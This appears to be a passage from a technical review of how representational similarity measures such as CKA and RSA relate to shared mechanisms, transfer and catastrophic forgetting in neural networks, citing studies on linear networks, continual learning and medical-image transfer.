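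Networks can have similar representations without sharing a solution to the task. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* (2026) compares two-layer transformers with two kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one step at a time. The five artificial tasks include modular arithmetic, formal languages and retrieving associated items. CKA between the architectures remained moderate even where all of them performed near chance. They could not have shared a correct method in those cases, so the similarity must have come from something else, such as the structure of the data or a common but unsuccessful heuristic.

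In a related result for large language models, Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to a group of models and measured the CKA between every pair. The average CKA was 0.897 for problems that at most four of 14 models solved, and 0.830 for problems that at least ten solved. Chance alone would make both numbers high, because each group had only about 200 problems while the models have well over a thousand units per layer, so the difference between the numbers is more informative than either level. Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to resemble each other, but they proposed this after seeing the result and have not tested it. In a separate comparison, models with random weights were more similar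 to one another (0.864) than trained models were (0.612).

Similar representations can still accompany similar mechanisms. *Towards Universality* (2025) compares transformers with Mamba, a language model of a different design, and finds that most of the features that sparse autoencoders extract are similar in both. The circuits that continue a pattern from earlier in the text also have analogous structures, but establishing this required a separate analysis of the circuits.

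### The score depends on the test inputs

Changing the test inputs can raise or lower the similarity score between two networks even if neither network changes. Dujmović and colleagues give a small mathematical example in which each object is a point on a plane. One system measures how alike two objects are by the straight-line distance between their points, and the other uses the angle between them from the origin. Among birds and bicycles, objects that are far apart also lie in different directions, so the two systems' measurements are strongly correlated. The correlation is low among dogs and aeroplanes, where distance and angle don't match in this way. Someone who tested only birds and bicycles would wrongly conclude that the systems measured similarity in the same way.

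In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) computed linear CKA between 64 image models on each of 23 datasets and checked whether the pairs of models that were most similar on one dataset were also most similar on another. The average correlation between datasets was 0.756, so the relative order of the pairs carried over fairly well. But similarities measured on medical images and photographs of aircraft correlated poorly with those measured on most other datasets. Models trained without labels kept their relative similarities more consistently than models trained to classify labelled images.

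The link between similarity and performance also depended on the dataset. On datasets confined to one subject, such as flowers, models with similar representations tended to have similar accuracy. On ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs of objects, many pairs of models were both accurate and dissimilar. Broad datasets can also hide differences between models. *Dogs aren’t Cars* (2026) reports that restricting the test images to dog breeds exposed disagreements that scores on broader categories had concealed. Any competent classifier separates dogs from cars, so a comparison that includes both raises models' scores for making an easy distinction.

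The equivalent in arithmetic would be to mix two-digit problems with 30-digit ones. A network that only separated short problems from long ones would then seem to treat addition and subtraction alike. A better test of whether it handles carries and borrows alike would compare problems of the same length, some with carries or borrows and some without.

### The same function with different geometry

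The converse inference, from different geometry to a different mechanism, is no safer. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove this for a network simple enough to analyse completely. It has two layers and no nonlinear steps, so it multiplies an input x by one table of weights, W₁, to get the hidden representation, and multiplies the result by a second table, W₂, to get the output:

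output = W₂W₁x.

Now take any invertible linear map Q of the hidden units. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁.

The hidden representation changes, and unless Q is a rotation or reflection, the distances between the representations of different inputs generally change too. So the network can compute exactly the same function with many different geometries. Braun and colleagues sort all the solutions that reach the lowest possible training error into four types, which differ in what they keep small, as measured by the sum of squared entries.

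| Solution type | What it keeps as small as possible | Does the task fix the geometry? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing besides the training error | no |
| Least-squares | the overall map from input to output, W₂W₁ | no |
| Minimum representation-norm | the hidden activations and the readout weights, W₂ | yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | both sets of weights, W₁ and W₂ | yes |

The general linear type includes every solution. A least-squares solution also ignores any input direction that never occurred in the training data, but its hidden layer is still almost completely unconstrained. The researchers demonstrated this by choosing weights that arranged the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, while the network still assigned each item to its correct place in a hierarchy. Within either of the two minimum-norm types, the hidden representations of networks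 trained on the same data can differ only by a rotation or reflection, which RSA with straight-line distances and linear CKA both ignore. The two types generally have different geometries, however, so a network of one type may not score as identical to a network of the other, even if both compute the same function.

The researchers also let networks drift at random among solutions of each type. The RSA score between two networks rose and fell unpredictably if either was a least-squares solution, whether or not they computed the same function. The score stayed constant if both were minimum-norm solutions. Similarly, how well linear regression predicted one network's representation from the other's depended more on the types of solution than on whether the functions matched.

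If a network applies the same W₁ to two domains, Q changes the representations of both without changing any answer. Stretching a direction along which the domains agree tends to raise their similarity, and stretching one along which they differ tends to lower it. In the three-input example, a readout could cancel the change in *a* that moved CKA from 0.32 to 0.95. A similarity score between addition and subtraction could therefore change substantially while the network's answers to both stay the same.

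Networks with nonlinear units have less freedom, but still a lot. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's output. Duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies also leaves the output unchanged. Braun and colleagues took a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits and reshaped its hidden activations on 1,024 images until the activations together resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same class for every image in the training set.

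Ordinary training may favour solutions with a fixed geometry. In the linear network, minimum representation-norm solutions are the least affected by random noise in the weights. Resistance to noise in the inputs and good performance on new data do not require a fixed geometry. The digit network acquired a geometry that reflected its task when training began from small random weights. Methods that keep weights small might therefore make similarity scores more meaningful, but a researcher would need evidence that the networks being compared have this kind of geometry.

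Symmetry in the inputs can leave the geometry of a representation undetermined even when training penalises large activations. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) starts with a network that encodes directions on a circle using four units, whose preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Each unit responds most strongly to its preferred direction, and its response falls to zero at 90 degrees on either side. Suppose the preferred directions are north, east, south and west. Inputs in these four directions then each activate a different single unit. If all the preferred directions turn by 45 degrees, each of the same inputs activates two units and shares one of them with each of its neighbours. A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly from either arrangement, yet the linear CKA between them, computed on these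 four inputs, is 0.82.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that rotating such an arrangement does not change performance on any task that treats all directions alike, provided the readout rotates with it. They then trained 1,000 networks to compress and reconstruct rotated versions of one handwritten character. The CKA between two networks fell as the angle between their arrangements grew (a correlation of −0.91), while the reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated with the arrangement (0.03). The effect on CKA fades when many units with broad responses cover the circle, but it can return during training. In one experiment, 15 units gradually aligned into four groups and behaved like only four units.

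The most extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted version of what the ordinary computation would have produced, so the two computations correspond exactly, although their representations may look unrelated. *Representation biases* uses this example to show that a system need not represent anything in a form that standard methods can read. It also notes that the technique is too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason why brains and trained networks have simpler representations.

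### What similarity can guarantee

Similarity does guarantee something under a stricter definition. In Almudévar and Ortega (2026), *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, two representations are similar only in relation to a chosen family of decoders, such as all linear maps. The usable information in a representation is the amount by which the best decoder in the family can reduce uncertainty about a target. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if, once a decoder has either one, the other adds no usable information about the answer. They are representationally similar if decoders can reconstruct each from the other. For representations Z₁ and Z₂, the practical score is

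similarity(Z₁ → Z₂) = 1 − (smallest mean squared error in predicting Z₂ from Z₁) / (variance of Z₂).

The researcher computes this in both directions and keeps the lower value.

With this definition, perfect representational similarity implies functional similarity. If a linear map turns Z₁ into Z₂ without loss, and a linear readout solves some task from Z₂, then applying the map and then the readout solves the task from Z₁. This argument requires the composition of the map and readout to belong to the chosen family, which is true of linear maps but not of every family of small networks. Functional similarity does not imply perfect representational similarity, because two representations can contain the same answer while differing in everything irrelevant to it.

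Almudévar and Ortega tested this on 58 image models, with 12,459 comparisons between layers. They measured functional similarity by stitching, which trains a small map from one network's representation into another's and then runs the second network's readout. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability that stitching preserved at least 95% of the original accuracy also approached 1. Many pairs with low representational similarity also stitched well, as the theory allows.

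The definition avoids the earlier counterexamples in different ways. A decoder cannot recover one network's hard feature from a network that computes only an easy one, so reconstruction fails in one direction even if RSA gives a high score. Networks with the same function but different geometry do not contradict the theorem, because it does not state that functional similarity requires representational similarity. The pixel network is harder to handle. On images with the added pixel, its representation and the ordinary network's both contain the class. If decoders could reconstruct each from the other, the two networks would count as functionally similar on those images, even though one uses the object and the other uses a pixel. The definition avoids a contradiction only because "functional" here refers to what a decoder could extract, rather than to how the network obtained it.

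The guarantee is also exact only at a score of 1. Because the score measures variance, a feature with 5% of the variance could be missing altogether from a pair that scores 0.95, and the hard feature in the two-feature network was about that size. Almudévar and Ortega found that CKA and RSA closely track their score in MLPs (R² of 0.94 and 0.91), but this does not extend the guarantee to those measures. The result also depends on the choice of decoders, since a larger family can make representations look more alike but not less. Estimating the functional score requires training a map in each direction. The experiments covered only image models and compared each network only with others of the same broad type.

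The theorem's main limitation for transfer is that it concerns two representations of the same inputs, while two domains have different inputs. Even a perfect score on well-chosen pairs would show only that the same information is available in both domains. The network might still use different components to process that information, so researchers turn to interchange interventions, which put an internal state from one task into a run of the other. But researchers usually use the same variance-based methods to choose which states to exchange. *Representation biases* warns that an intervention can therefore confirm that a prominent feature matters while missing a weaker but equally necessary one.

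## Why sharing can help, hurt or make no difference

Even if a network processes two domains with the same internals, training on one can improve performance on the other, harm it or leave it unchanged. All three outcomes can occur in a single training step of a very small network.

### One training step

The network turns an input x into a representation h(x). Its output is w·h(x), the sum of the representation's entries weighted by the readout weights w, and for now training changes only w. The error e is the target minus the output, and the loss is ½e². A step of gradient descent on an example A changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss on A fastest:

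change in w = η·e_A·h_A,

where η is the step size. Another example B depends on the same weights, so its output changes as well:

change in the output on B = η·e_A·(h_A·h_B).

The term h_A·h_B is the overlap between the two representations, which one finds by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. To first order, which means ignoring terms in η², the loss on B falls by

η·e_A·e_B·(h_A·h_B).

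For given errors, the overlap determines the size of the effect. If the overlap is positive, B improves when the two errors have the same sign and gets worse when they have opposite signs.

Suppose h_A = (1, 1), e_A = 1 and η = 0.1. If h_B = (1, 0), the overlap is 1 and the step raises the output on B by 0.1. If the output on B was too low, with an error of 0.5, the error falls to 0.4. If it was too high, with an error of −0.5, the error becomes −0.6. If h_B = (1, −1), the overlap is 0 and the output on B does not change. The helpful and harmful cases have the same representations, so no measure computed from representations alone could distinguish them.

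The neglected term matters when the network has little left to learn about B. If the error on B is only 0.04, the same step changes it to −0.06, so B gets worse even though the errors had the same sign. If the network already answers B perfectly, any overlap makes B worse. Much of the theory is therefore about forgetting, the loss of performance on an earlier task after training on a later one, because a network that has mastered the earlier task can barely improve on it but can get much worse.

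For whole domains, the first-order effect is a sum over all pairs of examples, one from each domain. Some pairs may help and others harm, so the total can be close to zero even when the overlap is large. The small median changes that Dymkiewicz and colleagues saw after fine-tuning could therefore come from little overlap, or from a large overlap in which the helpful and harmful effects mostly cancel.

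The overlap in this formula also differs from what CKA and RSA measure. Suppose a network represents three additions as (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the three matching subtractions as (0, −1), (0, 0) and (0, 1). Each set is a rotation of the other, so CKA and RSA both give a perfect score of 1. But every addition has zero overlap with every subtraction, so training the readout on one operation would not affect the other. The subspace overlap from the earlier section on measurement is also 0, which correctly reflects this lack of effect, though it too lacks a sign.

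Tang, Maddox and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure that includes something like the missing factor in *Similarity of Neural Networks with Gradients*. For each pair of inputs, they multiply the overlap of the two representations by the overlap of their gradients, which describe how each representation would have to move to change the loss fastest. They compare the resulting tables using CKA or a related measure. But they calculate the gradients from a smoothed version of the network's own predictions rather than the correct answers, so the score still does not reflect the network's errors.

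### All layers together

Ordinary training changes every layer. If g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two losses with respect to all the weights, a small step on A reduces the loss on B by approximately

η·(g_A·g_B).

With squared loss, g_A·g_B equals e_A·e_B·K(A, B), where K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). K is the sum, over all the weights in the network, of each weight's influence on the output for A times its influence on the output for B. The readout weights contribute h_A·h_B to this sum, so the overlap in the last layer is one part of it. For a small enough step, transfer depends on the two examples only through g_A·g_B. In this sense gradient alignment is the immediate cause of transfer, and shared features and circuits affect B only by changing this product.

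The product is the same if A and B swap places. The asymmetry between tasks that Siboni and Rostami found therefore has to come from something the one-step formula omits, such as the effects of many steps, or from the way accuracy depends on the loss.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, derived the equivalent formula for language models, which output a probability for every possible next token. The error is now a list with one entry per token. The entry for the correct token is 1 minus its predicted probability, and the entry for any other token is minus its predicted probability. The readout's contribution to the change in the log-probability of the correct token in B is

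η·(error list for A · error list for B)·(h_A·h_B),

and a second term covers the other layers. The overlap between representations in these models is typically positive, so Ren and colleagues expect the error lists to determine whether the strongest interactions help or harm.

One example from Ren and colleagues involves MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that the model should answer with a single letter, and GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems with written solutions. Training on each GSM8K solution slightly raises the probability of openings such as "To solve this". The effect on any one multiple-choice question is tiny, but it accumulates until the model stops answering with a letter. They call this erosion, and distinguish it from collision, in which a few examples with very large errors cause most of the damage. Leaving out the tokens with the largest errors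 reduced collision but had almost no effect on erosion.

Researchers tested the explanation of erosion by training a model to answer MMLU questions in one format, then fine-tuning it on GSM8K in the same format or a different one. The model became much worse at following the MMLU instructions when the formats matched, but largely kept this ability when the formats differed. It learned the mathematics in both cases, and swapping the formats reversed the pattern. The harm therefore changed with the alignment, but a new format can alter both the errors and the overlap between representations, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

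They also used the formula to look for helpful examples. Fine-tuning the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 5% of GSM8K examples with the best predicted effect gave 63.6% accuracy, compared with 61.0% for a random 5%. For Llama3.2-3B, accuracy was 31.3% compared with 29.5%. Both gains are modest but in the predicted direction.

The main limitation of the one-step formula is that it ignores how representations change during training. In very wide networks with suitable starting weights, representations barely change and K stays nearly constant, so the formula can describe a whole training run. Researchers call this the lazy regime. In the rich regime, the network learns new features, so an overlap measured before training may not predict the effect of thousands of steps well. Ren and colleagues observed a related change when they trained a model on about 100 million tokens of PubMed, a collection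 of medical text. Versions of the model from later in training learned mathematics, programming and general question answering more slowly than earlier versions. Restoring the original readout weights recovered part of the lost speed.

### Same features, different answers

In the one-step formula, overlap and agreement between errors are separate factors. For whole tasks, the corresponding distinction is between similar features and similar readouts. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) gives the example of sorting handwritten digits into odd and even or into small and large. Both tasks can use the same image features, but they need different readouts. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but could use the same readout.

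Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, found exact formulas for a simple case. Each task has a small set of hidden variables. One random table of numbers turns them into inputs and another turns them into target outputs. The correlation between the two tasks' input tables is the feature similarity, ρ_f, and the correlation between their output tables is the readout similarity, ρ_r. A linear network with a single set of weights learns the first task and then the second. On average,

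transfer = ρ_f·(2ρ_r − ρ_f),

retention = 1 − ρ_f²·(ρ_f² − 2ρ_f·ρ_r + 1).

Transfer is how much learning only the first task reduces the network's error on the second. Retention is how much lower the network's error on the first task is after learning both tasks than before any training. Errors are scaled so that the untrained network has an error of 1 on each task.

| Feature similarity | Readout similarity | Transfer | Retention |
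|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Identical features combined with unrelated readouts give the worst result in the table, an error twice that of an untrained network. The second task's inputs strongly activate what the network learned from the first task, so it produces large outputs unrelated to the right answers.

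More sharing can reduce transfer even when the tasks have something in common. For a fixed readout similarity, transfer is highest when feature similarity equals readout similarity, and it falls as feature similarity increases further. Hiratani also analysed the case where each task can use only a random fraction α of the inputs, which replaces ρ_f with α·ρ_f in both formulas. For two tasks with identical features and a readout similarity of 0.5, halving the inputs available to each task reduces sharing and so raises transfer from 0 to 0.25.

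The formulas assume a linear network, unlimited data, training to convergence, non-negative correlations and far fewer hidden variables than inputs. Hiratani tested the main predictions on a version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Retention of the first task was high when the second task scrambled the pixels. When the second task instead changed the relation between hidden variables and outputs, both transfer and retention fell below chance.

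### Forgetting at intermediate similarity

When the readouts are identical, forgetting in Hiratani's formula (1 minus retention) simplifies to [ρ_f·(1 − ρ_f)]². It is zero when the features are unrelated, because the tasks do not interfere with each other, and when they are identical, because learning the same task twice overwrites nothing. In between, learning the second task alters weights that the first one depends on, and forgetting peaks at 0.0625 when the similarity is one half.

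Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, had already found this pattern in image networks, after two CIFAR-10 experiments gave seemingly contradictory results. A network that first learned to distinguish two animals forgot less if the second task also involved animals than if it involved vehicles. But when the first task included both animals and vehicles, training on new animals harmed the old animal classes more than the vehicle classes. Ramasesh and colleagues explain that a network trained only on animals has no need to represent vehicles differently, so a vehicle task still overlaps with what it learned, whereas a network trained on both has learned to represent the two differently.

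Their mathematical model freezes the features after the first task and trains only the last layer on the second. The outputs for the first task then change by the one-step formula summed over the second task's examples. If every overlap is zero, the network forgets nothing. But overlap does not always cause forgetting, since repeating the first task involves plenty of overlap and does no harm. In a version with a separate output head for each task, the change is also proportional to the similarity between the heads.

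Researchers tested the model by rotating the second task's frozen features away from those of the first, and forgetting decreased as the features overlapped less. In another experiment with ordinary networks, they blended the first task's images and labels with those of a dissimilar task in different proportions. Forgetting was greatest for intermediate blends.

Ramasesh and colleagues also ran the kind of restoration experiment that premise 3 calls for, but on harm instead of help. After training on the second task, they reset some layers to their state at the end of the first. Resetting the later layers brought back much of the lost accuracy on the first task, and resetting the early layers brought back far less. The network's features for the first task were still largely there, but it had mostly lost the use of them. In one type of network, DenseNet, accuracy had fallen from 86.9% to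 47.5%, but a new linear classifier trained on its internal activations reached 80.2%.

Lee and colleagues analysed what happens when the features can change. A small "teacher" network defines each of two tasks by labelling random inputs, and a "student" network learns to imitate one teacher and then the other. The student keeps its first layer but gets a new output head for the second task. In the exactly solvable version, each teacher has one hidden unit, the student has two, the inputs have very many dimensions and every training example is new. Task similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two teachers' first-layer weights.

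Forgetting is again greatest at intermediate similarity. The researchers suggest that the student can assign a separate unit to each of two unrelated teachers, but has trouble separating correlated ones. In this setup, students with more similar tasks improve faster just after the switch to the second task. Later, many of them get stuck at a moderate error, although a student with random starting weights would have learned the second task without difficulty.

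A second set of experiments, on wide networks, varied feature and readout similarity separately. For a given total similarity, forgetting was worst when the two were roughly equal. In Hiratani's model, the worst combination is high feature similarity with low readout similarity. The output heads probably explain part of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues' student network can learn the new outputs in a new head, whereas Hiratani's network has to overwrite its only weights. Language models use one readout for every task, so they are closer to Hiratani's model in this respect.

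Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, explain the pattern in terms of individual features. In their model, a second task that activates none of the first task's features puts no pressure on those features to change, although weight decay, a common training setting that steadily shrinks weights, can still make them fade. The pressure is strongest when both tasks activate the same feature but it supports opposite answers in each task.

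In a case study they call preliminary, Masip and colleagues tracked features in a vision transformer as it learned one pair of CIFAR-10 classes after another. The important features of earlier tasks stayed active but weakened. Rebuilding the original readout from the altered features restored accuracy only on the first task, which suggests that the features had faded. Ramasesh and colleagues did see recovery, but they trained a new classifier on activations from throughout the network, so the two results are compatible.

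Forgetting does not always peak at intermediate similarity. Lee and colleagues cite work on the lazy regime in which forgetting increased with similarity. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) measured dissimilarity by the number of classes the tasks did not share, and found that forgetting increased with it. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies networks that learn by trial and error, reports no statistically significant independent effect of similarity. These studies vary different things under the name of similarity, so there is little reason to expect the same curve from each. Adding unshared classes, for example, probably changes both the features and the readouts a task needs.

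### When old features beat a fresh start

In practice, people usually want to know whether a pretrained network will do better on the new task than one trained from scratch. Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024) answer this for deep linear networks in *Features are fate*. Each of their two tasks is to compute a weighted sum of d random inputs. Each task's weights form a vector of length 1, and θ is the angle between the two vectors. The first task has unlimited data and the second has n examples, with γ = n/d.

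When pretraining starts from very small weights, the final representation keeps only the one direction that the first task needs. If the researcher then freezes the features and retrains only the readout on a second task, the error cannot fall below sin²θ, where θ is the angle between the two tasks' directions. With cos θ = 0.8, this floor is 0.36, however much data the second task has. A network trained from scratch on noiseless labels has an error of 1 − γ, where γ is the number of examples divided by the number of input dimensions, so its error reaches zero once the two numbers are equal. The frozen features therefore help only when γ is below cos²θ, or 0.64 in this example.

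Fine-tuning all the layers removes the floor. Its advantage over training from scratch is

(1 − γ)·(2·cos θ − 1) if γ is at most 1, and zero otherwise.

This formula follows from geometry. With fewer examples than inputs, the data leaves a fraction 1 − γ of the directions undetermined, and there the network keeps its starting values. A network that starts near zero has a squared error proportional to the squared length of the target vector, which is 1. A pretrained network starts at the first task's vector, whose squared distance from the target is 2 − 2·cos θ. Pretraining therefore helps only if cos θ is above one half, or the angle is less than 60 degrees. With half as many examples as inputs, pretraining reduces the error by 0.3 if cos θ = 0.8 but increases it by 0.2 if cos θ = 0.3, even though the tasks are still somewhat similar.

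Tahir and colleagues also found positive transfer when the pretrained features had no overlap with the target. When the labels are noisy and there are about as many training examples as input dimensions, a network trained from scratch overfits so badly that frozen features orthogonal to the target do better. The advantage disappears if training from scratch includes a penalty on large weights. So a gain from pretraining doesn't prove that the tasks share features.

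The same approach roughly predicted when frozen features would stop helping in two-layer ReLU networks. The paper also proves that standard distances between the two datasets need not track transfer. In the linear model, both tasks have the same input distribution, and transfer depends on how the second task's answers relate to the features the network has learned. However, keeping a single direction is an extreme case, and a network pretrained on varied data would need to keep many more.

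In a theory by Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung, the best representation also depends on the amount of data. *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* (John, 2026) explains that four geometric properties jointly predict performance on new tasks, including the number of dimensions and how well the representation separates different features. Compressed representations work best when examples are scarce, and richer ones work better when there are more examples.

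### Transfer and interference in people and networks

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, gave the same two tasks to 305 people and to two-layer linear networks. The learners first memorised where six plants belonged on a circle in summer and in winter. Each plant's two locations were separated by the same angle, such as 120 degrees clockwise, which served as the rule. The learners then studied six new plants. One group kept the same rule, while the rule shifted by 30 degrees for a second group and by 180 degrees for a third. The researchers then retested everyone on the first six plants without showing the correct winter locations.

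The networks did better on their first attempts at the new plants when the new rule was closer to the old one. However, when retested on the old plants after a 30-degree shift, they applied the new rule and had effectively lost the old one. After a 180-degree shift, they learned the new task more slowly but kept the old rule. Holton and colleagues measured the angle between the two-dimensional subspaces that the hidden layer used for the two sets of plants. It was 0 degrees when the rule stayed the same or shifted by 30 degrees, and 90 degrees when the rule shifted by 180 degrees.

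Opposite rules interfere least, probably because they make the tasks as a whole unrelated instead of opposed. The network gives a summer and a winter location for every plant. With opposite rules, the similarity between the winter targets of an old and a new plant is equal in size and opposite in sign to the similarity between their summer targets. The products of the two pairs of targets therefore cancel, which is probably why the networks gave the new plants a separate subspace.

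People showed the same trends, though less sharply. After a small shift, they adapted to the new plants more easily than after a large one, and were also more likely to use the new rule on the old plants. After the 30-degree shift, 47.5% of participants mostly applied the new rule at the retest, while the others returned to the old one. The researchers call the first group lumpers and the second splitters. On a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy, lumpers' accuracy fell by 0.06 when the new plants appeared, and splitters' fell by 0.21. Lumpers were also better at inferring winter locations they had never seen, but worse at remembering individual summer locations.

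Holton and colleagues inferred shared representations in people from behaviour alone, because they had no brain recordings. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, Menghi, Johnston and colleagues recorded brain activity with magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields. People who learned two tasks with similar structures had correlated activity for the two, and performed worse than people whose tasks had different structures. With practice, the performance gap narrowed and the representations became more distinct. Sharing did some harm in both experiments, but in this one it had no overall benefit.

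Holton and colleagues could test this more directly in networks, because they could change how much the networks shared between tasks without changing the tasks. Using the 30-degree shift, they trained some networks from small starting weights (the rich regime) and others from large ones (the lazy regime). The angle between the two subspaces was about 0.5 degrees in the rich networks and 75 degrees in the lazy ones. When the new plants appeared, accuracy fell by 0.17 in the rich networks and 0.43 in the lazy ones. At the retest, the rich networks used the wrong rule with probability 1.0 and the lazy ones with probability 0.20. The networks that shared more gained more on the new task and lost more on the old one, although starting weights affect more than the overlap between tasks, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of sharing.

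## What pretrained image networks carry over to a new task

Researchers had an early chance to test the shared-internals explanation in image recognition, on networks that people used in practice. Developers typically pretrained a network on the ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned it on a smaller collection, such as chest X-rays. Researchers measure transfer by comparing this network with one trained on the same X-rays from random weights.

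The common explanation for a gain is feature reuse, meaning that features the network learned from ImageNet, such as edges, textures and object parts, remain useful for the new task. But pretrained weights also differ from random ones in other ways. Their typical size in each layer is different, which affects how fast gradient descent makes progress. They are adapted to low-level statistics of images, such as how often each pixel value occurs. They also lie in a region of weight space from which training may reach good solutions more easily. Any of these differences could help a network learn from X-rays even if its features for fur or wheels were not useful.

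### Copying and freezing layers

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, tested features by reusing them for a second task instead of comparing them. They randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into halves A and B, each with about 645,000 images, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, on each half. They then copied and froze the first n layers of the A network and trained the remaining layers on B from random weights. If the resulting network matched the 62.5% accuracy of one trained entirely on B, the copied layers were general enough for both halves.

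Lower accuracy could have two causes. The copied features might be too specific to A, or freezing might have separated neighbouring layers that had adapted to each other during training. To distinguish these, the researchers also copied the first n layers of the B network, froze them and retrained the rest on B. These frozen features had been learned on B itself, so any drop in accuracy had to come from separating the co-adapted layers.

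The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. With three, four or five copied layers, accuracy fell mainly because of broken co-adaptation. Specificity to A was the main cause only with six or seven copied layers. The researchers also divided ImageNet into 551 classes of man-made things and 449 of natural ones, to make the halves as different as possible. With seven copied layers, this split lost about 25 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 8 for the random halves. Even features from the dissimilar half worked better than frozen random filters, which left accuracy near chance once they filled three or more layers.

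The same control would improve experiments on premise 3 that freeze shared components to see whether a gain on B disappears. Some of the drop in performance may come from separating components that had adapted to each other. A fair test would therefore also freeze the same components in a network that never trained on A and compare the two drops.

When Yosinski and colleagues let the layers copied from A keep learning on B, the networks were on average 1.6 points more accurate than networks trained only on B. Their lead was 1.4 points over control networks that started from copied B layers and trained for just as long. The controls also inherited trained weights but had never been trained on A's images, so weight scale is unlikely to explain this gain.

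### Keeping the scale of the weights and discarding the features

Medical images look very different from ImageNet photographs, so feature reuse should be harder. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained networks on about 250,000 photographs of the retina and 223,000 chest X-rays. They scored each network by AUC, the probability that it rates a diseased image above a healthy one. On the retina task, the standard network ResNet-50 reached 96.7% from pretrained weights and 96.4% from random ones. Four simpler networks, between a third and a twentieth of its size, gained at most 0.1 points from pretraining. On X-rays, pretraining helped with some diseases and hurt with others.

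With only 5,000 retina images, pretraining raised ResNet-50's AUC from 92.2% to 94.6%. But two of the simpler networks reached 93.6% from random weights and gained only 0.1 and 0.3 points from pretraining. Much of ResNet-50's gain may therefore have come from offsetting the disadvantage of training a large network on little data.

Pretraining also made networks learn faster, and Raghu and colleagues tested whether the speedup depended on the learned features. For each layer, they drew new random weights with the same mean and variance as the pretrained ones, which preserves the scale of the weights but destroys the features. Networks that started from these weights still learned considerably faster than networks that started from ordinary random weights. With 10,000 retina images, ResNet-50's final AUC was 93.3% from ordinary random weights, 94.4% from random weights with the pretrained scale,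 and 94.8% from the pretrained weights, so scale alone gave about three quarters of the gain in AUC.

Some features did carry over. When only some layers were given their pretrained weights, the first layer produced the largest single increase in training speed. Filling that layer with Gabor filters instead had the same effect. These filters are striped patterns, generated by a short formula, that respond to edges at particular angles. The network therefore benefited from starting with such features, but they did not have to be learned from ImageNet.

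*Transfusion* also shows why similarity between a trained network and its starting checkpoint is weak evidence of reuse. According to a version of CCA, the lowest layers of ResNet-50 stayed similar to their pretrained state during fine-tuning. But they also stayed fairly similar to their starting state when training began from random weights, which contain no learned features to reuse. A large network can apparently fit the medical data while changing its lowest layers very little. A better indication of reuse is how much more similar the layers stay when they start from pretrained rather than random weights, and this difference was clear only in the lowest two stages.

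Two ResNet-50s fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights had a similarity of 0.87 in the first layer, compared with 0.65 for two networks trained from different random weights. In the last block of layers, the scores were 0.31 and 0.28, so sharing pretrained weights made little difference there.

Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) later repeated the weight-scale experiment in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* and reached a narrower conclusion. On five medical datasets, they compared networks that started with random weights, with only the scale of the pretrained weights, and with the full pretrained weights. They tested two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process the patches as tokens. The table gives results for one network of each kind. The scoring method varies between datasets, but a perfect score is always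 1.

| Dataset (number of images) | ResNet-50: random | ResNet-50: scale only | ResNet-50: full weights | DeiT-S transformer: random | DeiT-S: scale only | DeiT-S: full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (3,662) | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 |
| Mammograms (10,239) | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.907 | 0.895 | 0.949 |
| Skin (25,333) | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.824 |
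| Chest X-rays (224,316) | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 |
| Lymph node tissue (327,680) | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.962 |

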